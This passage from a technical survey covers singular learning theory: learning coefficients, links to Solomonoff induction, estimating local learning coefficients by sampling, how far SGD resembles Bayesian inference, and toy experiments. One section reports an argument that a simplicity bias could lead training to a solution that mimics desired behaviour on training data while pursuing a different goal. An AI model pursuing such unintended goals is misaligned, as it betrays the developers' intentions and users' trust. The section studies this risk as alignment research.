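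Murfet's reply similarly split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data could generalise at all, given that the BIC would reject it. He thought that singular learning theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-sample limit and about how closely training resembles Bayesian inference. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the datasets people care about. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from answering this question, because nobody understands what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models or what makes a dataset natural. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

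Murfet also conceded that he had met people who believed the theory had settled the harder question, and that Skalse's complaint about how its supporters had presented it was fair. He saw more promise in using the theory to study how structure emerges during training, and Skalse agreed that it might help there. Skalse also called his own polynomial artificial and expected low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but he objected that the theorems do not establish this fact about neural networks.

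They continued to disagree about how much the theorems contribute. Murfet argued that the theorems reduce the harder question to a more definite one. The expected loss on new data is roughly the best achievable loss plus a term proportional to 1/n, whose size depends on λ and a second quantity, the singular fluctuation. The question is then why these two quantities are small for neural networks on natural data. Foré likewise objected that the theory does address generalisation, through the λ/n formula for the extra loss of Bayesian predictions. He added that deep learning researchers are mostly interested in other cases, such as networks trained by gradient descent on limited data.

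Skalse preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. In his view, networks generalise because a randomly chosen parameter is much more likely to give a simple function than a complex one, and because training behaves much like random sampling among the functions that fit the data. He argued that these assumptions make the learning coefficient unnecessary. He acknowledged that his account also assumes that real problems tend to have short descriptions, and that mathematics cannot establish this.

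Another argument in the discussion was meant to derive the bias from the theory itself. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and we fit a network with four. The spare unit creates extra degeneracy, so λ is lower than it would be if generating the data required all four units. Networks would then learn simple data more easily than complex data. Skalse answered that this helps only if small networks resemble the processes that generate real data, a premise this argument also lacks.

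Skalse also doubted that the posterior would concentrate at singular points in networks of rectified linear units. He considered the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero on the same cross as x²y². The band of nearly optimal parameters around this cross has the same width along each arm, whereas the band for x²y² widens towards the centre. The posterior for min(|x|, |y|) therefore doesn't concentrate at the crossing point. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes an analytic loss, because min(|x|, |y|) has a crease and is not analytic. Whether real networks behave more like the smooth case is an empirical question.

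### Low learning coefficients and short descriptions

Murfet's replies to Skalse explain why a low learning coefficient (λ) is not the same as a short description. Kolmogorov complexity counts the bits needed to specify a program, while the learning coefficient measures how many more bits it takes to refine a parameter that is already almost right. One therefore cannot defend the preference for degeneracy simply by citing the traditional arguments for Occam's razor.

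For example, let w be a coin's probability of heads, with a uniform prior. If the true value is 1/2, a few symbols describe it exactly. If it is a typical real number such as 0.7310…, whose digits follow no pattern, no finite description is exact. The learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases, because we have to locate one number with increasing precision.

Longer programs can also have lower learning coefficients than shorter ones. Suppose read errors affect only the ten entries that a Turing machine uses, and no single error changes an answer. The earlier bound then gives λ ≤ 10/4 = 2.5. A machine that uses six entries and lacks this protection can have λ = 3, so Bayesian inference would favour the longer program. Murfet warned more generally in 2024 against assuming that the simplicity bias of Bayesian inference in neural networks is a bias towards short descriptions.

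A connection does exist for codes designed around a particular model. Einar Urdshals and colleagues constructed one in 2025, which Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, took as their starting point. It has two parts. The sender first transmits a codeword for some distribution in the model, and then encodes the data using that distribution. A more exact codeword is longer but makes the data shorter to encode. If the model contains the true distribution, one can choose the code so that its total length exceeds that of a code based on the truth by

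λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

This is the complexity penalty in the free energy. It appears here because n examples justify describing the distribution only to within a KL divergence of about 1/n. The result explains why some true distributions take fewer bits to describe than others within a given model. But the codeword identifies only the distribution and not its implementation, so the result gives no reason to believe one implementation over another that makes the same predictions.

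Troiani and Murfet wanted a result that does not assume a particular model. They used the Solomonoff distribution, named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general theory of prediction in 1964. It gives the probability M(z) that a universal machine fed random bits produces output beginning with the string z. M(z) is the sum of 2 to the power −ℓ over all the minimal programs that produce such an output, where ℓ is a program's length in bits. Strings with short programs therefore have high probability, and −log M(z) acts as a code length.

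Some of these programs are samplers, which contain a set of instructions and use the remaining random bits as coin flips. Troiani and Murfet build a sampler that imitates Bayesian inference in a chosen model. It begins with the whole parameter space as a single box and then repeats the following steps for each observation t:

- Cut the current box in half along every axis and move to one of the pieces, chosen according to its prior probability. Repeat until the box is small enough for observation t.
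- Take the parameter at the centre of the cube that contains the current piece.
- Output an observation drawn from the model at that parameter.

A box is small enough when the log-probability of any observation differs by at most 1/t² between the box's centre and any other point in it. In one example, each observation is a single bit that equals 1 with probability (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16, where w₁ and w₂ are uniform between 0 and 1. The sampler draws the first bit using the centre of the unit square, where this probability is 5/16. For the second bit, it moves to one of the square's four quarters. For the third, it cuts twice more and moves to one of 64 small squares, where it stays for the fourth.

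The errors 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … add up to at most π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the sequence is. The sampler's probability of producing a dataset therefore matches the marginal likelihood to within a factor of about 5.2. This argument works only because we use one fixed program for every sample size. If we had to supply n as an input, encoding it would typically take about log n nats, which is as large as the term we are trying to measure.

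The universal machine can run this sampler, so its contribution is part of M. If Watanabe's conditions hold, it follows that

−log M(data) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The model must be computable, with finitely many possible observations whose probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number. The constant includes the length of the sampler and its description of the model. If that length is 1,000 bits, it adds 693 nats to the constant, while λ log n is only 35 nats with λ = 5 and 1,000 examples.

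An upper bound doesn't show that the two kinds of simplicity agree, because M also includes every other program. Suppose the true probability of a 1 in the example is exactly 5/16. A short program can then generate bits with that probability without using w₁ or w₂, and its code length is nL_n(w₀) plus a constant. The Bayesian sampler's code length is ½ log n greater, because the sampler has to estimate w₁ + w₂ from the data. For any true distribution that a program can compute, the bound in terms of λ is likewise loose by an amount that grows with n.

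The bound is tight, up to a constant and with high probability, if the true parameter is drawn from the prior. But highly singular truths, such as ab = 0 in the product model, are usually special cases that such a draw almost never produces.

The two measures also treat equivalent programs differently. If two programs produce the same output and one is ten bits shorter, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight in M, however much data there is. In the space of noisy Turing machine codes, the odds between equivalent programs can grow without limit as data accumulate. Neither ratio depends on which program generated the data, so a program that is short on the chosen universal machine gets the extra weight even if a longer one generated the string.

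### What philosophers ask of simplicity

Philosophers of science have looked for reasons to prefer simple theories without assuming that the world is simple. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity matters for predictive accuracy. They relied on the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's theorem that a model's fit to old data overestimates its fit to new data by an amount that grows with the number of adjustable parameters. A simpler family of curves can therefore predict better even if we know it is false. The λ/n formula is a similar result for singular models. Neither result helps us choose between two implementations that make the same predictions.

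Kevin Kelly argues that preferring the simplest answer consistent with the evidence minimises, in the worst case, how often a scientist changes their mind on the way to the truth. This does not imply that the simplest answer is probably true. Suppose a scientist is counting the components of a mixture, and some components may show up only with more data. If they always adopt the smallest number consistent with the evidence, they change their mind only when a new component appears. If they guess a larger number, they may have to lower it and later raise it again. Kelly's argument requires data that would eventually expose a wrong answer. No amount of input–output data would do that for the scanning and counting programs, so the argument does not apply to them.

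Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, propose a way to learn assumptions about structure from evidence. They arrange hypotheses in levels. In their curve-fitting example, the bottom level contains particular curves, the next contains families such as straight lines and quadratics, and the one above that contains the choice between polynomials and sums of waves. Each higher theory assigns probabilities to the theories below it. Data bear directly on the curves and, through them, on the families. Henderson and colleagues argue that such models can account for scientists' preference for simpler theories.

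Their examples from biology come closer to supplying the missing premise. Naturalists once placed living things on a single scale, the great chain of being, until Linnaeus found that a branching tree organised them better. Naturalists compared the two structures indirectly, by how well specific classifications of each kind fitted the data. Biologists have found that different animals share many genetic and molecular mechanisms, so it is reasonable to expect that findings about the connections between nerve cells in a sea slug will help to explain those in humans.

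One could support a preference for degenerate structures in the same way. Suppose engineers open 20 devices of the same kind and find the more degenerate of two equivalent mechanisms in 18 of them. If all frequencies were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next device has that mechanism is 19/22, or about 86%. That is a good reason to expect it in a device that nobody can open, with odds of about 6 to 1. Since these odds come from inspecting mechanisms, another thousand outputs from the sealed device don't raise them to a million to one.

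Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest a more general source for the premise. They posit that the world contains algorithmic structure, and cite earlier work proposing that simpler algorithms for a given process are more likely. They also mention evidence that similar computational structures emerge in networks of different sizes, though they acknowledge contrary evidence. The similarity could mean that the structures reflect the world, but a bias shared by the networks would also produce it.

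### Simple solutions that are wrong

In the same paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a bias towards simplicity can be dangerous when training AI systems. They define AI alignment as ensuring that a system tries to do what a person wants. They observe that most current methods try to achieve this by changing the training data, for instance by adding examples of good behaviour or rewarding responses that people prefer. The data affect the network's internal structure only indirectly, and that structure determines how the system behaves in new situations.

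In AI alignment, the correct solution is the one the developers intended. Human values are complicated, so that solution may well be the more complex one. A simpler solution might reproduce the desired behaviour on most training examples while pursuing a different goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that many data distributions allow simplistic and dangerous alternatives of this kind. This concern is consistent with the view that simple algorithms often describe the world, because human values can be complex even where physical processes are simple.

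If the simple solution has a slightly higher loss, the posterior shifts away from it once there are enough data, as in the earlier crossover calculation. But if the two solutions behave identically on every training input and differ only in situations that training never covers, more data of the same kind increase the preference for the simple solution, even though it is the wrong one. If its learning coefficient is lower by 3, the odds in its favour grow as n³.

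Training examples on which the solutions differ would change this. If one example in a thousand favoured the intended solution by 5 nats, the simple solution's advantage of 3 log n would disappear after about 5,100 examples, ignoring constants. But developers can add such examples only if they know when the unintended solution would go wrong. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires a theory of how data shape a network's internal structure. They consider the objections that such a theory may be unnecessary or out of reach. They answer that shallow empirical knowledge alone did not make earlier powerful technologies safe, and that the project's difficulty doesn't make it any less necessary.

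## Measuring degeneracy in trained networks, and how far training resembles Bayesian inference

To apply the free energy theorem to a trained neural network, we need an estimate of its local learning coefficient (LLC) and a reason to think that gradient descent favours the same regions as the posterior.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Lau and colleagues adapt the idea behind WBIC to the neighbourhood of a single trained parameter w*. They sample parameters near w* and measure how much the loss rises on average. The density they sample from is proportional to

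exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²)

with β = 1/log n. The first term weakens the data, as in WBIC. The second is a restraint that keeps the samples close to w*, and a larger γ pulls harder.

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. It starts at w* and repeats three operations:

- Compute the loss L_B and its gradient on a small random batch of examples.
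- Move a short distance downhill, with a pull back towards w*.
- Add Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction.

For a step size s and standard Gaussian noise z, one step is

w ← w − (s/2)·[nβ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s·z

After discarding the early samples, we average the remaining losses and compute

λ̂ = nβ·(mean sampled loss − L_n(w*))

By the same argument as for WBIC, the average excess loss is about λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ leaves λ.

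Suppose a network has 20 parameters and we have 10,000 examples. Then log n is 9.21 and nβ is 1,086. If the loss is 0.3000 at w* and averages 0.3046 over the samples, the LLC estimate is 1,086 × 0.0046 = 5.0. A regular model with 20 parameters would have an LLC of 10, and its sampled loss would average 0.3092.

The estimate describes the shape of the loss at the scale the samples reach, which may differ from its exact shape at w*. For K = w⁴ + 0.01w², the earlier example of an approximate singularity, the exact coefficient is 1/2. With 500 examples, the estimator would give about 0.26 if we ignore sampling noise and the restraint. This is close to the 1/4 that governs the free energy at this sample size, so Vaintrob's objection to exact coefficients does not apply to the estimate in this case.

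### Tests on networks with known coefficients

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn. With two matrices, it is the reduced-rank model. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi derived the learning coefficient for any number of layers, which gave researchers known values to test their estimates against.

Lau and colleagues generated random networks of six sizes and estimated the LLC of each.

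| Approximate parameters | Examples | Sampling steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

They report that the estimates match the theoretical values at every size, and plot the relative errors without giving an average. The estimates stayed accurate when estimation started from a parameter found by training, as it must in practice, instead of from the true parameter.

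But their comparison has a gap, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient among all perfect solutions, while the sampler started from a randomly chosen one. In the 4×4 model with two hidden quantities and a true matrix of zero, the smallest coefficient is 3.5. A solution that sets all the incoming weights to zero and keeps two independent sets of outgoing weights is also perfect, but its LLC is 4, so an estimate of 3.5 there would be wrong even though it matched the formula.

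In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator on a nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the whole dataset at each step and corrects its numerical errors. Their estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This agreement is evidence that small batches do little harm, but it cannot show that either method found the right value, because nobody had calculated that value for a deep nonlinear network.

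### How the estimate goes wrong

Lau and colleagues say the step size is the most important setting. If it is too small, the samples do not spread far enough and the estimate is too low, while too large a step causes numerical errors that inflate the estimate or make the sampler diverge. They recommend running the sampler until the sampled loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate.

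The formula also assumes that w* is at a local minimum. In the 20-parameter example, suppose training stopped at a point whose loss is 0.002 above the minimum. The samples would still average about 0.3046, but the starting loss would be 0.3020, and the estimate would fall from 5.0 to 2.8. If the starting loss were 0.3060, the estimate would be −1.5. A true LLC is never negative, so −1.5 is clearly wrong, but 2.8 is plausible and the error could go unnoticed.

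A stronger restraint stops the sampler from moving into regions of lower loss, but it can also make the estimate reflect the geometry less accurately. For K = w⁴ and 10,000 examples, γ = 1 gives an estimate of 0.247, close to the correct 0.25. With γ = 100, the restraint largely determines how far the samples spread, and the estimate drops to 0.10.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed the gap in the earlier comparison by using deep linear networks with an exact LLC for each starting point. They tested five samplers at the most degenerate solutions of networks with up to about 100 million parameters. They also tested less degenerate solutions, but only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact values take too much computation in larger ones.

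Plain SGLD was accurate at the less degenerate solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In the 10-million-parameter networks, the step sizes that brought its average error near zero also made many runs diverge. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of settings, but their estimates were too high at the less degenerate solutions. Both errors tend to exaggerate the difference between more and less degenerate solutions, which matters less if we only want to rank them. The adaptive variants also ranked networks more reliably.

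There is no general proof that these samplers converge for such models. Existing proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with the parameters. In a three-layer linear network, the loss is a polynomial of degree six, so its gradient grows as the fifth power of the parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the samplers' success as an open theoretical problem.

Linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their learning coefficients always equal half the number of independent conditions that a nearby perfect solution must satisfy. By contrast, K = w⁴ has one condition (w = 0) but a coefficient of 1/4, not 1/2. Estimates that are accurate for linear networks may therefore be less accurate for nonlinear ones.

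### Gradient descent on the cross

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves downhill on the loss of one random batch after another. SGLD does this too, but adds noise of a fixed size in every direction. SGD's only noise comes from the choice of batch, and its size and direction change from place to place in parameter space. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like a Langevin sampler if this noise were the same everywhere and equal in all directions.

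The product model y = a·b·x + noise illustrates the difference between training and Bayesian inference. Suppose x has no influence on y, so the perfect solutions form a cross where a = 0 or b = 0. Training starts at a random point in the square from −1 to 1. If gradient descent takes tiny steps on the average loss, a² − b² never changes. A run that starts at (0.8, 0.6) therefore ends at (0.53, 0), and only about 3.5% of runs end within 0.1 of the centre. The posterior puts about 14% of its probability within that distance with 10,000 examples, and 39% with a million.

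When SGD uses one fresh example at a time with learning rate η, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g², where g is the prediction error times x. On the cross, g² averages 1, so with η = 0.01, a² − b² shrinks by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps, or about every million steps with batches of 100. If training runs long enough, it ends at the centre almost every time. SGD can therefore favour the degenerate point either more or less strongly than the posterior does, depending on the learning rate, the batch size and when training stops.

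Lau and colleagues found a similar dependence in ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on small colour photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimated LLCs and better accuracy on new images, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. Training therefore seems to favour degenerate solutions in a realistic network. But the strength of this preference depends on training settings that do not appear in Bayes' rule, so the posterior alone cannot explain it.

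### The functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often SGD finds each function with that function's posterior probability. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from random starting points, stopping each when it classified all the training examples correctly, and recorded the labels each copy gave to a fixed test set. They counted copies with the same labels as the same function, and took a function's share of the runs as its probability under SGD.

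They estimated the Bayesian probability of each function with a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide. The two probabilities correlated closely across several kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and data including handwritten digits and film reviews. The Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions near the top of that range. These results support the account of generalisation that Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, later preferred to singular learning theory, in which the choice of optimiser is a second-order effect.

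This is good evidence that SGD resembles Bayesian inference at the level of functions. It is less direct evidence for real networks of finite width, where Florian Wenzel and others found larger differences in 2020, as Mingard and colleagues note. It also provides no evidence about implementations, because the scanning and counting programs would count as one function here. The correlation would be the same even if SGD found only counting programs while the posterior favoured scanning.

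### Training as diffusion through a porous material

Different implementations are different points in parameter space, so to compare them we need a theory of where SGD ends up. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate eventually fluctuates around an optimum, and that one can tune it to approximate a posterior. The analysis assumes a quadratic loss near the optimum, which excludes degenerate solutions.

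Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to remove this restriction by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the low-loss parameters as the pores. In open space, a diffusing particle's typical distance from its start grows as t^(1/2). Dead ends and narrow channels slow it down, so the distance grows as t^(1/d) with d greater than 2. They set

d = 2λ/d_s

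where λ is the LLC and d_s, the spectral dimension, measures how quickly training reaches new low-loss parameters. The diffusion coefficient is then D = ξ^(2−d), where ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion.

In a region where D is roughly constant, they derive a long-run distribution for SGD. With a friction constant set to 1, it is

p(w) ∝ exp(−L_n(w)/D)

With a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)). SGD therefore samples from a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/(nD). Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this tempering as a correction for accessibility, since SGD cannot easily reach some regions that the posterior includes.

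Taken literally, the formula implies that SGD behaves as if it had 1/D examples. If D does not fall as the dataset grows, more data will not strengthen SGD's preference for degenerate solutions the way it strengthens the posterior's. The derivation also applies only within one region at a time, so it does not give the relative odds of regions with different LLCs.

The theory assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state, and it does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. It also replaces the noise, which varies by direction, with a single number. The proof shows that the error from this replacement shrinks as the learning rate falls or the batches grow. But the noise itself shrinks at the same rate, so the proof does not show that the noise becomes equal in all directions. On the arms of the cross, for instance, batch noise has no component along the arm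 at any learning rate.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the predicted motion of the weights in small language models and image classifiers. Power laws fitted it well, with r² of at least 0.98. As predicted, d_s never exceeded λ, but this is a weak test of the LLC's role because they calculated d_s as 2λ times the fitted exponent. The prediction therefore holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ.

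To compare SGD with the posterior directly, they trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions almost coincided, with a KL divergence of 0.009. However, they had chosen ξ by how well the predicted SGD distribution fitted the observed one. Their choice of 0.5 also seems to conflict with their statement that diffusion is faster where the LLC is small, because with ξ below 1 the formula makes D larger where the LLC is large.

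### Posterior odds and training frequencies

A sceptic can accept the posterior calculations and still deny that they predict the outcome of training. In the earlier six-parameter model, the posterior increasingly favours one of two regions as the data grow, although both make identical predictions. But if training runs start evenly split between the regions and gradient descent adds no noise, each run stays in the region where it began, so half the runs end in each region however many examples there are.

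The posterior odds between regions could still predict how often training ends in each, even if SGD samples the posterior inaccurately within them. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* points out that a posterior sample lands near a given minimum with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum. Training could favour minima in the same order if noise often carried networks out of less degenerate regions, or if more starting points led to the more degenerate ones. Mingard and colleagues' findings make this plausible for functions. Lau and colleagues say only that they suspect the LLC's role extends to SGD.

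One could test the reply by training many networks on datasets of different sizes and counting how often they reach each solution. In the six-parameter model, for example, the posterior odds grow about a hundredfold with every tenfold increase in data. Training frequencies might rank the solutions in the same order but change much more slowly.

### What a measured LLC describes

The LLC depends on both the weights and the data used to measure the loss. Suppose a rectified linear unit is never active on the training inputs. Its outgoing weights can then take any value without changing the loss. If we add inputs that activate the unit, those weights start to affect the loss, and the LLC can rise even though the network is unchanged.

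The learning coefficient also depends on the model, as the earlier polynomial examples showed. Lau and colleagues construct a model in which a random lookup table has a learning coefficient of 1/16, while the identity function has one of 1/2. They consider the example contrived and think LLCs in neural networks may depend less on the choice of model, but they leave this to future work.

Suppose two networks make identical predictions on all inputs, and accurate estimates put their LLCs at 5 and 8. Then the loss is more degenerate around the first network but, as with the scanning and counting programs, this is no evidence about which network generated the data.

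## Experiments on small networks with competing solutions

Researchers can choose a small network and a task whose main solutions they already know. They can then calculate or estimate each solution's learning coefficient and check which solution the posterior favours, which one gradient descent finds, and whether either matches the process that generated the data.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Nelson Elhage and others introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can store more quantities than it has hidden units. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with six inputs and two hidden units. In each example, one randomly chosen input has a value between 0 and 1 and the other five are zero. The network multiplies the inputs by a 2×6 matrix W to get two hidden values, then multiplies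 these by the transpose of W to get six numbers. It adds a bias to each number and replaces negative results with zero. The loss is the squared distance between the output and the input.

Each of the six inputs has a column of two numbers in W, so we can draw the columns as points in a plane. Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the hexagon, every input has its own corner, and the network reconstructs all six with some error. In the pentagon, five inputs have corners, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12.

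| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

We can get these coefficients by counting the conditions each solution places on the network's 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases) and halving the total. The hexagon imposes 17 conditions, because rotating the whole polygon doesn't change the output, so λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth input's bias and both its weights can also vary slightly without changing the output, which leaves 14 conditions and λ = 7. If the network instead outputs a constant guess of 1/12 for the sixth input, those three parameters are fixed again.

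The pentagon should therefore dominate the posterior when there are few examples, and the hexagon when there are many. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should come at about 600 examples. They then sampled from the posterior for ten datasets of each size and sorted the samples by their number of corners. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, the sorting became unreliable, and they advise against drawing strong conclusions from those results.

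This directly tests the trade-off between loss and degeneracy, with exact coefficients and a real posterior. The test isn't very precise, because a difference of 3 nats in the constants would move the crossover by more than 150 examples.

The pentagon is also simpler in a way unrelated to λ, because it ignores one input. But it makes different predictions from the hexagon, so the experiment doesn't show which of two equally accurate implementations the posterior would prefer. All six inputs vary in the data, and the hexagon is the only one of the three polygons that represents them all. The posterior moves to the hexagon because its loss is lower, even though its λ is higher.

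Chen and colleagues also trained networks by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss had plateaus that matched the known critical points and dropped suddenly between them. Each time the loss dropped, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases".

In one typical sequence, a network moved from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a constant guess. But Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the posterior favours the hexagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart, or the loss between them too high, for training to have a reasonable chance of making the move.

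They therefore propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also switches between those two solutions at some sample size, but the posterior can switch without a matching move in training. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw and is inconclusive for two.

One weakness in the evidence for the hypothesis is that Chen and colleagues started one set of runs near a square solution so that the networks would pass through several solutions. The loss also isn't analytic at the square solutions, so one of the theorem's conditions fails there. Some LLC estimates at the most degenerate solutions were negative and so clearly wrong, although Chen and colleagues report that the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly.

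In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared Bayesian inference with training in a one-layer attention network that had to learn to copy. Attention is the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) uses. They derived the network's posterior and found that the copying pattern appears abruptly once there are enough training data. They saw the same abrupt change in both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with the Adam optimiser. In a simplified, linear form of attention, most of the change was gradual, so the abruptness depends on the architecture as well as the task.

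### A finite list of tasks

In the toy model, the solution that represents every input eventually dominates the posterior. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which training may never settle on the solution that matches the data's source.

A transformer reads 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers. A hidden list of eight weights, t, links x to y:

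y = t·x + noise

The list t is the task, and it stays the same throughout a sequence. The network has to predict each y from the pairs before it. Carroll and colleagues drew M tasks from a Gaussian distribution and generated all the training sequences from those M tasks.

There are two natural ways to make the predictions. A memorising predictor stores the M tasks, weights each one by how well it fits the pairs so far, and averages them. This gives the lowest possible expected loss on these data. Ridge regression instead treats t as a fresh draw from the Gaussian, and would be the best predictor if every sequence had a new task.

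Suppose, for example, that x is a single number and there are only two tasks, with slopes 2 and −1. The noise has variance 0.125, as in the experiment. After one pair, x = 1 and y = 1.8, the memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to slope 2. Ridge regression doesn't use the list of tasks and estimates the slope as 1.8/1.125 = 1.6. After many pairs, both would give nearly the same answer.

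The memorising predictor matches the process that generated the data, because that process chooses from a fixed list. As the list grows, the predictor has to store more, so we expect its LLC to rise. Its advantage in loss over ridge regression also shrinks, because a long list of Gaussian draws increasingly resembles the Gaussian itself. This makes the experiment a strong test of the claim that the preferred solution is structurally correct, because with a long list of tasks the simpler solution is not the true one, and a preference for simplicity can be distinguished from a preference for truth.

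Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of 1 to 32,768 tasks, and also on unlimited new tasks.

| Number of tasks | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | Went straight to the memorising predictor |
| 6 to 8 | Moved partly towards ridge regression, then to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Approached ridge regression, then changed to memorising |
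| 182 to 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | Went to ridge regression and stayed there |

Testing the networks on tasks outside the list revealed the temporary ridge solution. When the list held 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on tasks outside it first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialised.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the crossover between a simple solution and a more accurate one, with training time playing the role of sample size. The LLC estimates partly support this explanation. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the LLC of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the detour first appeared. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which they did not expect. They suggest that the trained networks may only approximate the memorising predictor.

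An LLC is defined for a network's parameters, so the researchers could not measure it for the two ideal predictors and used fully trained networks instead. For ridge regression, they used the LLC that networks trained on long lists converged to. The comparison assumes that a ridge solution would have a similar LLC on short lists, although an LLC depends on the data as well as the weights.

The results count against any general claim that the preferred solution is structurally correct. With 362 or more tasks, the networks ended up with a method that ignores the fixed list of tasks the data came from. With 16 to 128 tasks, they found the solution that matches the list, but only after approaching the simpler method that ignores it.

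Some of the networks end up with the wrong solution whichever stage of data generation we treat as the true process. Ridge regression could be considered correct because it matches an earlier stage, in which a Gaussian produced the tasks. In that case, the networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached the correct solution and then moved away from it.

With the longest lists, the networks also departed from what Bayesian inference predicts. The memorising predictor has a lower expected loss for any finite list, so given enough data the posterior should always move to it, but the networks did not. Carroll and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The networks may have been too small, trained for too short a time, or lost the ability to change, or training may follow a different rule from Bayesian inference. A preliminary analysis did not settle the matter.

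### A mouse that ignores the cheese

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. Its policy determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free energy theorem to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible one. Their generalised posterior is proportional to

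exp(−nG_n(w))·φ(w)

where G_n is the regret estimated from n episodes and φ is the prior. The free energy of a region is then nG_n + λ log n, plus smaller terms.

The proof requires that no episode's return exceed the best policy's expected return from the same starting position. This is true if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy. For a region around a suboptimal policy, one must also check a variance condition similar to relatively finite variance in the original theorem.

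The scale of the rewards affects when the posterior switches from one policy to another. Ordinary Bayesian inference has no equivalent, because the likelihood determines how many nats to subtract for an error. Suppose one policy has an LLC 98 lower than a second policy's and a regret 0.1 higher. Ignoring constants, the posterior switches from the first to the second at about 8,900 episodes. If we double every reward, the switch happens at about 4,100 episodes, although neither LLC has changed.

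Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simple grid world. A mouse moves around an 11×11 grid and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Training usually passed through three stages. The table shows LLC estimates from 25 networks.

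| Stage | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of stage while the LLC rose sharply, as in the toy model of superposition. Ranking the policies by LLC also matches an intuitive ranking by simplicity, because the random policy ignores the cheese and the final policy always depends on its position. This supports the claim that simple solutions tend to be more degenerate, at least in one environment and network design.

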